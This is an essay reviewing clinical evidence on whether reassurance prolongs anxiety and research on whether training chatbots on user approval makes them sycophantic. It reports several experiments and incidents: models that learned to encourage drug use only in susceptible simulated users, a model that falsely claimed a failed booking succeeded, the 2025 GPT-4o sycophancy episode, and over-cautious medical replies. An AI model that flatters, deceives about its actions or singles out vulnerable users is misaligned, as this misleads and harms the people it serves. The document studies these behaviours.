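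The difference in unnecessary visits between Gemini and Qwen is large even for 21 questions. The evidence on symptom checking is much weaker, with five replies against three, and the two raters agreed on that tag barely more than chance would predict. They agreed perfectly on medical visits, but the ten replies they both read included only one case. Patients chose the questions, and no clinician judged the answers. The team also tested only single replies, from models that have since been replaced by newer ones. The results show that over-cautious replies happened, but not that they are more common or more harmful than comforting ones.

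The obvious defence of caution is that missing a heart attack is far worse than wasting an appointment. Guo and colleagues answer that a question's wording often reveals anxiety, so a chatbot can adapt to anxious people without becoming careless with everyone else. Their results give this limited support, because the three chatbots raised anxiety as a possible factor in only 33 to 43 percent of their replies, even though people with experience of OCD had supplied the questions.

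Guo and colleagues coded direct reassurance as neutral because it may bring temporary relief and still hinder recovery. Qwen, which never suggested an unnecessary visit, reassured people most often, while Gemini did the reverse. Three chatbots are too few to establish a trade-off, but a developer who trained only against alarming replies could easily end up with more soothing ones. Replacing reassurance with more warnings would not solve the problem, since it would give Ruth more to check. The first answer she received contained both reassurance and warnings, and an anxious person can turn even sound advice about watching for changes into a nightly inspection.

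One of GPT-5's replies suggests a middle course between the two. Doctors had judged the user's chest pain harmless more than 20 times and had advised against seeking more reassurance. GPT-5 said the risk of an emergency was low and advised against going to the emergency department. It also suggested ways to manage the anxiety and recommended a therapist, but it still recommended a cardiologist.

### Where the sides part

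None of these positions requires a chatbot to be cold or to withhold a plain first answer to a medical question. They differ on five questions.

1. Does giving relief cause anxiety to persist? If anxious people merely ask more often because they are more anxious, comforting them does little damage and withholding comfort gains them nothing.
2. Does training on approval produce comforting replies? They might instead come from system prompts, or from the human writing that models learn from first.
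3. Do current chatbots give such replies, and do their users fare worse? A chatbot might reassure people constantly without doing most of them any lasting harm.
4. Can developers use later outcomes in training? If follow-up data are too noisy to learn from or too intrusive to collect, changes to the product become the more realistic remedy.
5. Who should decide when a person is better off without comfort? Anderson and colleagues admire the parent who refuses a child candy, while one user in Lai's collection compared the removal of GPT-4o to a "tyrant parent" yanking the plate away.

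## Clinical evidence: does giving relief keep anxiety going?

The theory that reassurance feeds anxiety comes partly from work with people who feared they were ill. Salkovskis and Warwick (1986), in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*, studied severe health anxiety, then called hypochondriasis. They proposed that patients stay anxious partly because they keep checking their bodies and asking others whether anything is wrong. They regarded both habits as avoidance, which keeps patients from facing the fear long enough to change their minds about it.

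Salkovskis and Warwick tested the theory on two patients, measuring how medical reassurance affected each one at first and later. The results fitted the theory, and a treatment designed to eliminate reassurance worked quickly. In a later review, *Cognitive therapy in the treatment of hypochondriasis*, Warwick counts both patients as successes for cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT), which tries to change what people believe as well as what they do. That makes the result harder to interpret, because the patients may have improved because their beliefs changed, not because the reassurance stopped. Two patients are also too few to show how common the pattern is. Later studies have covered far more people, but most only observed who asks for reassurance and who is anxious.

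### Who asks, and what they want

Six of the ten patients with OCD and six of the ten with health anxiety told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that they asked for reassurance to prevent a catastrophe or prepare for one. Seven of the OCD patients, but only two of those with health anxiety, wanted someone else to share the responsibility if things went wrong. Six OCD patients said they needed certainty, but none of the patients with health anxiety did. Five patients with health anxiety and two with OCD asked for reassurance to improve their mood.

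Some patients sought reassurance without asking a question. One woman with OCD would pretend that the bathroom tap was doing something odd so that somebody else would come and look at it. That person would then be the last to have seen the tap, so the woman would not be to blame for a flood. The OCD patients listened closely to the answers and watched people's faces for signs of doubt, while those with health anxiety often dismissed an answer almost at once. The researchers had chosen all twenty because they sought reassurance excessively, so the interviews show what the habit is like but not how many anxious people have it.

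*The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* makes a larger comparison, between 53 patients with OCD and 591 university students and staff who reported no psychiatric diagnosis. They all rated how many times they would seek the same piece of reassurance, where 1 meant once, 2 meant two or three times, and 3 meant four to six times. The patients averaged 2.4 and the others 1.7, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. Psychologists consider that large, but the two groups overlap a good deal. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would score higher than a randomly chosen student or staff member only about three times in four, so asking twice is fairly normal. The students and staff were also younger and mostly women, while most of the patients were men.

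Patients with more severe OCD symptoms took more care over how they asked for reassurance. Everyone filled in all the questionnaires at one time, so the study cannot show whether asking worsens symptoms or results from them. Bikem Haciomeroglu, who conducted the study, built a statistical model in which OCD symptoms lead to reassurance seeking, but acknowledges that the effect may also run the other way. A few studies do establish which came first. Christensen and Haynos describe one in which female college students who sought more reassurance later had more symptoms of eating disorders. But a student who was already becoming unwell might have started asking before she noticed any symptoms.

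Patients agree that the relief is brief, though these studies did not measure how long it lasted. Halldorsson and Salkovskis cite an earlier study in which the benefit shrank over the medium and longer term, but people with OCD still felt better when they got reassurance than when they didn't. Other patients reported that reassurance calmed them but made them more eager to ask again. Their urge to ask was even stronger when nobody reassured them. Over an hour or an evening, then, giving reassurance looks like the kinder choice, so any harm must build up over a longer period.

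Emotional support seems to work differently. The OCD patients who could give examples of seeking it said they did so rarely, without feeling compelled, and usually when they felt low or hopeless. They wanted affection or encouragement and did not scrutinise the person who gave it. They thought it helped them and strengthened their relationships. Few of the patients with health anxiety had sought it. Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest that these patients consider their fears reasonable, whereas people with OCD often partly recognise that theirs are not. Someone who knows that a fear is probably false can ask for help coping with it, but Ruth thinks her mole may be cancer and wants to know whether it is.

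People looked for reassurance online long before chatbots. Research cited by Karr suggests they do this about as often as they ask other people. Those who want emotional support are more likely to turn to a person, and those who feel ashamed or fear judgement are more likely to use the internet. Psychologists call it cyberchondria when repeated searching about health leaves people more worried. Karr connects it with information overload and with algorithms that detect a health worry and then show the person more about it. But frightened people also search more, so a link between searching and fear does not show that searching causes the fear. The effect of searching may also depend on how anxious the person already is, as Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues found.

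### Experiments with checking and reassurance

The most direct test would randomly assign anxious people to have their questions answered, or not, every day for several weeks. Researchers have mostly run shorter and less direct experiments. In one that Haciomeroglu mentions, participants who faced a greater threat and more responsibility for preventing it reported a stronger need to check and to ask for reassurance than the others did. The experiment shows that fear makes people ask for reassurance, but it leaves open whether asking prolongs the fear.

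Experiments on checking are more informative, since many clinicians regard reassurance seeking as a kind of checking done by someone else. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy volunteers operate a gas stove on a computer screen. Some checked the stove repeatedly, while others did the same with a set of light bulbs. Everyone then checked the stove one last time and answered questions about it. Both groups remembered the stove's state equally accurately, but the people who had checked it repeatedly had less vivid and less detailed memories of the last check and trusted them less.

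Confidence probably falls because each check resembles the one before, so the details blur. In 2006 Adam Radomsky and colleagues found the same loss of confidence with a real kitchen stove. That same year, Meredith Coles and colleagues reported that ten checks were enough to produce it.

Volunteers were randomly assigned to check the stove repeatedly, so existing anxiety cannot explain the result. Trying to become certain can create doubt, even in people who had none. Ruth's second question fits this pattern, because she asked it out of doubt that she had described the edge of the mole properly. But the volunteers were healthy, the sessions were short, and the researchers measured confidence in a memory, not fear. The parallel is also loose because someone who asks a chatbot gets a new answer each time.

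Doctors sometimes order diagnostic tests mainly to reassure patients. In 2013 Alexandra Rolfe and Christopher Burton pooled randomised trials comparing patients who did and did not have such tests, all with symptoms that were unlikely to mean anything serious. The tests did little to reduce worry or anxiety, and on average they did not make patients more anxious. They may have led to slightly fewer visits to the doctor afterwards. This is the best evidence that a single round of reassurance does most people no lasting harm, although a small group could have become worse without changing the average much.

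*Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, published in 2004, examined how doctors' reassurance related to patients' later anxiety. Patients were less anxious immediately after their first consultation, but the fall was unrelated to the amount or type of reassurance they had received. A week later, anxiety had risen more among those whose doctors had reassured them by setting out a plan. Doctors may make more plans for patients with worse prospects, however, and these patients have more reason to worry. By the next appointment, patients who had received more unprompted reassurance had also become more anxious, whether or not they were prone to health anxiety, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors. The study gives some reason to doubt that reassurance has lasting benefits, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

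### When relatives give the answers

A relative who answers the same worry every evening is the closest human parallel to a chatbot. Researchers usually measure this kind of help with the Family Accommodation Scale. Its versions have 12 to 19 questions, which an interviewer, a relative or the patient completes. The questions cover how often the relative did things such as reassure the patient, wait for a ritual to finish, join in with it or change the family's routine during the past week or month. The answers add up to a single score.

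Pellegrini, Tardivo and colleagues (2025), in *Pooled frequency meta-analysis of family-accommodation (FA) in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)*, combined 39 studies of 2,750 patients and 3,666 relatives or other carers. They estimate that 93 percent of carers accommodated the illness at least once a week and 48 percent at least once a day. Reassurance was the most common form, with 65 percent of carers giving it weekly and 30 percent daily. The share of carers who accommodated daily varied widely between studies, from about 15 percent in some to 80 percent in others.

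Families accommodate more when the illness is more severe. *Family accommodation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Hermida-Barros and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 108 studies and 8,928 people with OCD, reports a moderate correlation of 0.42 between accommodation and severity. Differences in one therefore account for about 18 percent (0.42 squared) of the differences in the other. The review *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* lists 17 studies of accommodation in OCD, all but one of which found a significant link.

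For anxious children, the strength of the link between parents' accommodation and the child's anxiety depends on who answers the questions. Lebowitz, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship of Family Accommodation with Pediatric Anxiety Severity*, found a moderate correlation when parents reported both. The correlation was small when children reported both, or when parents reported the accommodation and children reported the anxiety. A worried parent may give high scores on both questionnaires, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

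Severe illness also causes accommodation, because a child who panics at bedtime gives parents more to respond to than a calm one. The scale counts responses to symptoms, such as helping with a ritual, so its scores will almost inevitably correlate to some degree with symptoms.

Pellegrini and colleagues go further and suggest that accommodation is mainly a by-product of OCD. They point out that patients whose families accommodated a great deal before treatment improved about as much as other patients. Hermida-Barros and colleagues estimate the difference in improvement at −0.03 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Accommodation also fell by 2.00 standard deviations when therapists treated the patient alone, compared with 1.17 when treatment involved the family. These figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't prove that individual treatment is better at reducing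 accommodation, but they suggest that families have less need to accommodate once the patient is better.

These findings are also compatible with accommodation doing harm. In treating OCD, therapists often ask patients to stop seeking reassurance and relatives to stop giving it. If this removes a harmful influence, patients who had more of it beforehand would not necessarily do worse. Pellegrini and colleagues also found that accommodation was no more common in studies of more severely ill patients. However, nearly all families accommodated every week, so there was little variation to analyse, and study averages can hide differences between families. Each of their comparisons between how common accommodation was and how well treatment worked used only five studies.

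If accommodation makes OCD worse, treatments that target it should work better than treatments that don't. The reviews that Pellegrini and colleagues summarise give mixed results. One review, of 37 studies of children, found that adding family-directed work did not significantly improve symptoms. Another, of 29 studies, found that it helped patients function in daily life but did not further reduce their OCD symptoms. Results for adults look better. *Family and Couple Integrated Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Adults with OCD* combined 15 studies in which relatives or partners took part in treatment. Patients became less anxious and had fewer OCD symptoms, and there were early signs that they did better than patients treated alone. But relatives in such programmes usually learn several things at once, so the results can't show how much stopping reassurance matters.

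### A trial that treated only the parents

Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, tested whether children would improve if only their parents changed. At the Yale Child Study Center, they randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to one of two treatments. In the first, therapists met only with the parents and used a programme called Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), which teaches parents to accommodate less. In the second, therapists gave the child CBT. Hicklin reports in *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*, an article for the US National Institutes of Health, that the parents in this second group received only information about the therapy.

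The main results below come from the abstract and from Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020), a press release about the trial. The people who assessed the children's diagnoses did not know which treatment each child had received.

| | SPACE | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Children assigned | 64 | 60 |
| Whom the therapist treated | Parents only | Child only |
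| Number of sessions | 12 | 12 |
| No anxiety disorder afterwards | About 60% | About 60% |
| Significant improvement in symptoms | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Change in family accommodation | Larger fall | Smaller fall |

This was a noninferiority trial: Lebowitz and colleagues tested whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a margin they considered acceptable. It was not, whether independent assessors, parents or children rated the anxiety. Parents in both groups also felt less stressed, and families were satisfied with both treatments.

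Of the 124 children, 97 completed every session and assessment, and dropout was similar in the two groups. The improvement rates match 42 of 48 children in the SPACE group and 37 of 49 in the CBT group, which add up to 97, so the percentages apparently exclude the 27 who did not finish. If the recovery rates also exclude them, and none of the 27 recovered, recovery falls to about 45 percent with SPACE and 49 percent with CBT. In groups this small, chance could easily produce the 12-point difference in improvement or hide a real difference of 15 points or more in recovery.

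The trial had no untreated group, so some of the children might have improved anyway. Other research makes this less of a worry. *Efficacy and acceptability of parent-only group cognitive behavioral intervention*, a meta-analysis of six randomised trials with 407 participants, found that children whose parents received treatment ended up 0.72 standard deviations less anxious than children on a waiting list. This fairly large effect shows that therapists can help anxious children without treating them directly. But these programmes taught parents a range of skills, so the children may not have improved because their parents accommodated them less.

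SPACE also changes several things at once. Besides answering repeated questions, accommodation includes staying home with an anxious child, sleeping beside them and speaking for them in company. Parents also learn a new way of responding, which might help even if they kept reassuring the child. The SPACE parents reduced accommodation more than the CBT parents, but their children did not clearly improve more. Reducing accommodation could still have helped, since CBT helped in ways SPACE did not, such as by teaching children directly how to cope. To separate these causes, a trial could teach some parents the new way of responding without asking them to accommodate less.

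Two reasons for caution are that Lebowitz, who ran the trial, also developed SPACE, and that 83 percent of the children were white. Later studies are encouraging but small. Ghodrat, Aghebati and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the effectiveness of online supportive parenting intervention (SPACE)*, randomly assigned the parents of 49 Iranian children aged 6 to 9 to SPACE or to another programme for parents. Anxiety fell in both groups, but more with the other programme. In *Tele-SPACE*, which had no comparison group, 50 mothers took part in groups by video at a public clinic. They reported accommodating less and seeing less anxiety in their children, and the children themselves reported less separation anxiety.

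Even so, the Yale trial is stronger evidence of cause than any correlation between accommodation and severity. The therapists never met the children in the SPACE group, so the treatment probably helped the children through their parents. The trial suggests that an anxious person's surroundings can help keep the anxiety going, and that other people can change those surroundings without being cold.

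### What parents say instead

SPACE teaches parents to support a frightened child, not to ignore them. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the plan for a Dutch study of children with OCD, describes the programme as 12 weekly one-hour sessions. Parents first discuss the child's problems and the reasons for the programme. They then practise supportive responses before they try to stop accommodating the anxiety. After that, they go through all the ways they accommodate it and choose one to change.

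The parents write the child a letter explaining what they will do differently, so a parent who has been answering thirty questions a night doesn't stop without warning. They then keep to the plan, with the therapist's help if the child reacts badly. Once they have succeeded with one habit, they choose another.

In a supportive response, the parent acknowledges that the child is frightened and expresses confidence that the child can cope with the feeling. Karr gives the example of a parent who tells a teenager that being without a phone is hard and that the teenager can manage. Neither part of the response predicts whether the feared thing will happen. If a child is afraid of burglars, "You'll be fine, nobody is going to break in" is reassurance, while "I can see you're scared, and I know you can handle feeling scared" is support and remains true even if the child hears a noise downstairs.

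Reply B in the toy model is close to this, though it did not tell Ruth that she could cope with the doubt. SPACE also relies on more than a single reply, because the parents know the child, have explained the change in advance and will still be there the next day. They can also tell whether a stomach ache is caused by school or by appendicitis. The trial therefore supports this way of responding as part of a planned treatment for children with a diagnosis. It did not test whether these words help adults, or whether they help when a stranger says them.

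### Evidence for allowing some reassurance

Stopping reassurance can cause harm. All twenty patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed became more fearful when they could not get reassurance. Those with health anxiety mostly described growing anxiety, while those with OCD also felt angry, frustrated or abandoned. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare suddenly banning reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively.

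In *Treatment of Obsessive Compulsive Disorder and Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, a later study of one older patient, Halldorsson and Salkovskis question the assumption that reassurance is simply bad and that relatives should always refuse it. They suggest helping patients ask for support instead of reassurance, which changes both the request and the response.

This is part of a wider debate about safety behaviours, the things people do to feel protected in a situation they fear. Someone afraid of fainting might carry water everywhere, and someone afraid of germs might carry wipes. Therapists have traditionally asked patients to give these up during exposure, because otherwise they may credit the water or the wipes when nothing bad happens. In *Safety behaviour: A reconsideration* (2008), Stanley Rachman, Adam Radomsky and Roz Shafran argued for their "judicious use". If a few precautions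 early in treatment make exposure bearable, more people may start and finish it.

In 2011, Rachman and colleagues tested whether giving relief keeps anxiety going in students who feared contamination. The students repeatedly touched something they found contaminating. Half of them cleaned their hands with a wipe after each touch, and the other half did not. Fear fell substantially in both groups.

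Experiments on fear of enclosed spaces have given conflicting results. In 2004 Mark Powers, Jasper Smits and Michael Telch found that people benefited less from exposure when they had safety behaviours available, even if they did not use them. If the same is true of chatbots, simply having one available could make exposure less effective. But Jennifer Sy and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2011 and did not find this effect. In 2016 Ann Meulders and colleagues pooled the research and found no convincing evidence in favour of either removing safety behaviours or adding them.

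Clinicians should therefore not assume that every comfort hinders recovery. However, a student who uses a wipe has already touched the frightening object and will soon touch it again, whereas reassurance can remove the uncertainty the person was supposed to practise tolerating. Advocates of judicious use also mean limited help during treatment, usually at the beginning. One reassuring answer that persuades Ruth to put off further questions until morning might qualify, but an answer every time she asks would not.

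Clear information can also reassure people for some time, especially if it comes early enough. In *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance*, a 2007 trial, Keith Petrie and colleagues gave some patients with chest pain a pamphlet explaining what a normal result would mean before they had an exercise test of the heart. Some also discussed it with a researcher. Those who had the discussion were the most reassured by normal results, and the difference lasted for at least a month. The patients had come about chest pain rather than an anxiety disorder, and they learned how to interpret a result before they received it. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to explain at the start how much can be judged from a description of a mole, and which changes would justify asking again.

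### Who is at risk, and how much asking is too much

For people with OCD who seek reassurance daily, there is good reason to believe that routine answers help keep the problem going. Their relief fades, they ask again, and effective treatment usually involves going without the answer. But none of this research separates reassurance from the rest of treatment and measures its effect over several weeks. For anxious children, the Yale trial makes it likely that accommodation as a whole matters, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from answering questions.

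The evidence on health anxiety is weaker. It comes from the two patients from 1986, interviews, and studies of internet searching that cannot separate cause from effect. The explanation that relief rewards asking is also incomplete for the patients who get no relief from reassurance, though repeated asking may still keep their attention on the illness they fear. The trials of medical tests give no reason to withhold a straight answer from people without an anxiety problem.

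No study has found a threshold number of questions beyond which reassurance becomes harmful. Checking a stove ten times was enough to weaken people's confidence in their memory, but the participants were healthy and did all the checks in one session. Students and staff without a diagnosis commonly seek the same reassurance more than once. Whether anything has changed since the last answer is a better guide than the number of questions. Someone who asks again because a mole has started to bleed has new information, and a chatbot should answer fully. When Ruth asks again because the first answer no longer feels certain, another answer of the same kind is unlikely to reassure her for any longer.

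The SPACE trial gives some support to the toy model's assumption that a supportive reply makes later episodes milder. There is much less evidence for its assumption that each reassuring reply makes the next episode worse. If reassurance instead has no effect on later episodes, supportive replies take 13 episodes in the model to catch up with reassuring ones. Someone who asks every night reaches that point in less than two weeks, but someone who asks once a month takes about a year.

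## Does training on approval make models more agreeable and comforting?

Even if reassurance prolongs anxiety, training on approval adds to the harm only if people prefer comforting replies and the training makes chatbots give more of them. Researchers have tested both conditions, but mostly by studying agreement and flattery rather than comfort.

### Do people prefer validation?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared people with 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model received 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. It also received 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged that the poster behaved badly.

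On the requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. The models endorsed 47 percent of the potentially harmful acts and sided with 51 percent of the Reddit posters.

In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the main results for advice and harmful acts count only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern. On the Reddit posts, the models could answer only with a verdict for or against the poster, so a model answering at random would have sided with about half of the posters. The 51 percent could therefore reflect poor judgement as well as a bias towards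 the user.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The team randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

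People who talked to the approving chatbot rated its replies 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They felt 25 percent more in the right than the other group and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. Some participants described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In one of the imagined disputes, the team varied the chatbot's tone separately, and a friendlier tone made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict.

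People do like validation, but the experiments compared it with condemnation. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. For Ruth, the alternative to reassurance is a kind reply that leaves her doubt open, which she might rate much higher than a scolding. The participants were also judging a quarrel, not trying to get rid of a fear, and they reported only whether they intended to return.

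Companies train chatbots on people's choices between replies, so those choices are more direct evidence. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of such choices. In HH-RLHF, hired workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public who compare chatbots online, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how much each reply validated what the user had said.

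| Collection | Preferred reply validated more | Equally | Less | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more validating reply about 59 percent of the time in the first two collections and 52 percent in the third. This preference is weak, but in the toy model, strong training turned an even weaker one into a chatbot that almost always gave reassurance.

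Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable, because it occurred in cases where the user was right. When users made a correct factual claim, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When they made a false claim about morals or relationships, it was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. They add that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right could still learn that agreement in general is rewarded.

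Chatbot Arena is the collection closest to Ruth's thumbs-up, because its voters are ordinary users. In that collection, the difference rose from 8 points when the stakes were low to 16 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 3 at high stakes, so the pattern may depend on who is judging and what they were asked to judge.

### What happened when companies trained on preferences

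In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how such preferences reach a model. They analysed 15,000 choices between replies in the HH-RLHF dataset and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. But truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

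The researchers next studied the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As Claude trained with this reward model, it became more likely to praise arguments the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers had a different model write up to 32 replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected replies repeated mistakes less often. Claude was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage of training, so the text and example replies it had learned from earlier probably contributed.

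In another test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user with a correction. The reward model scored agreement above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, although agreement still beat them 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on how the alternative is worded. Reassurance would probably beat a blunt refusal to reassure Ruth in most comparisons, but it might not beat a thoughtful, supportive reply.

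The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in a product used by millions of people. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. It was also studying how models mirror users and how users come to rely on them emotionally, but had not yet made this research part of the release process.

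It is unclear from this episode how much of the shift in ChatGPT's behavior came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the same update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have caused the shift. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require training the same model with and without them and comparing the results. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

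OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That August, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but it did not explain how, or whether thumbs-ups still counted towards the reward.

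### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) controlled the whole experiment, so they could isolate the effect of user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. They then repeatedly trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and collected new conversations with simulated users.

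In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another set, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

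Not every user would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers ran the therapy conversations again with only a small share of users who did. The background information described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when the susceptible users made up 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

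Standard tests for sycophancy did not detect the problem. After training in which 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as it had before. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but not reliably. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead.

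These results show what a model can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined the ratings. Encouraging someone to take drugs is also far more extreme than telling Ruth that her mole looks harmless.

Still, anxious users often reveal their anxiety in what they write, such as "sorry, I know I keep asking". A model could learn to reassure these users more than others, and the difference would barely show up in tests that average over all users. Filtering would probably work less well than it did in the therapy conversations, because a judge who reads one conversation can see that encouraging drug use is wrong, but would see nothing wrong with a true answer about a mole.

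Williams and colleagues also expect real users to reward some replies whose harm appears only later, but the conversations in their study lasted only one or two exchanges. When they tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

### Training for warmth

People may reward a kind manner, so it matters whether making a model kinder also makes it more agreeable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The experiment did not test whether training on approval makes models warmer, because it used no ratings.

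The team tested the models before and after this training on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The figures below are averages over all five models and all four subjects.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
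| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

On medical questions without any additions, the increase was 8.6 points. To check whether the training had damaged the models in general, the researchers also trained three of them on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all their ability in mathematics and general reasoning, and they refused harmful requests as often as before. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

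Ibrahim and colleagues tested sadness, anger and happiness but not fear. If fear has the same effect as sadness, a warm model may be more likely to tell someone who writes "I'm scared, I think this is melanoma" that it could well be. That answer would be sycophantic, but it would alarm the user.

### Changing what the grader rewards

In a 2026 experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the feedback signal by replacing human raters with an AI grader and changing its instructions. They chose 20 qualities that most people would want in a chatbot, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each one. The request did not mention sycophancy, yet some of the instructions rewarded it. The supportiveness instructions favoured replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony instructions favoured replies that "avoid contentious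 corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each quality, the researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a grader that rewarded the quality and one with a grader that rewarded its opposite. They then measured inappropriate agreement, which means validating something the user said when the reply should have corrected or questioned it. After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the qualities did this in 39.9 percent of replies, and the models rewarded for the opposites did it in 36.9 percent. A model trained with neutral instructions did it in 37.9 percent.

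The average difference is only 3 points, but it went the same way for all 20 qualities and grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points after ten steps. For supportiveness, it reached 6 points. The two copies differed only in what the grader rewarded, so this is good evidence that the feedback signal can change how agreeable a model becomes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers had picked qualities that were likely to produce the effect. When they chose 20 others at random, some made the model more agreeable and others less. The grader was also an AI following written instructions, so unlike Ruth, it felt no relief.

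Some agreement arises after training, when a model is given information about the user. The same team sent 14 larger models messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. The description raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, which fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Without the description, the models' rates ranged from 0.2 percent to 48 percent. The rest of a model's training can therefore make such agreement very rare, at least on a test like this one, whatever effect training on approval has.

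### True answers to a repeated fear

A model could be bad for Ruth even if it almost never agrees with a false claim. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes sycophancy as agreement with a belief the user has expressed. But the belief an anxious person expresses is usually their fear, so reassuring them means disagreeing with it.

Daniel, another invented user, has OCD. After washing and rinsing his daughter's plate, he tells a chatbot that he thinks he has poisoned her with washing-up liquid. A sycophantic chatbot might say that he is right to be worried. If the developer has trained this fault away, the chatbot correctly says that a trace of ordinary washing-up liquid on a rinsed plate will not poison a child, and Daniel calms down.

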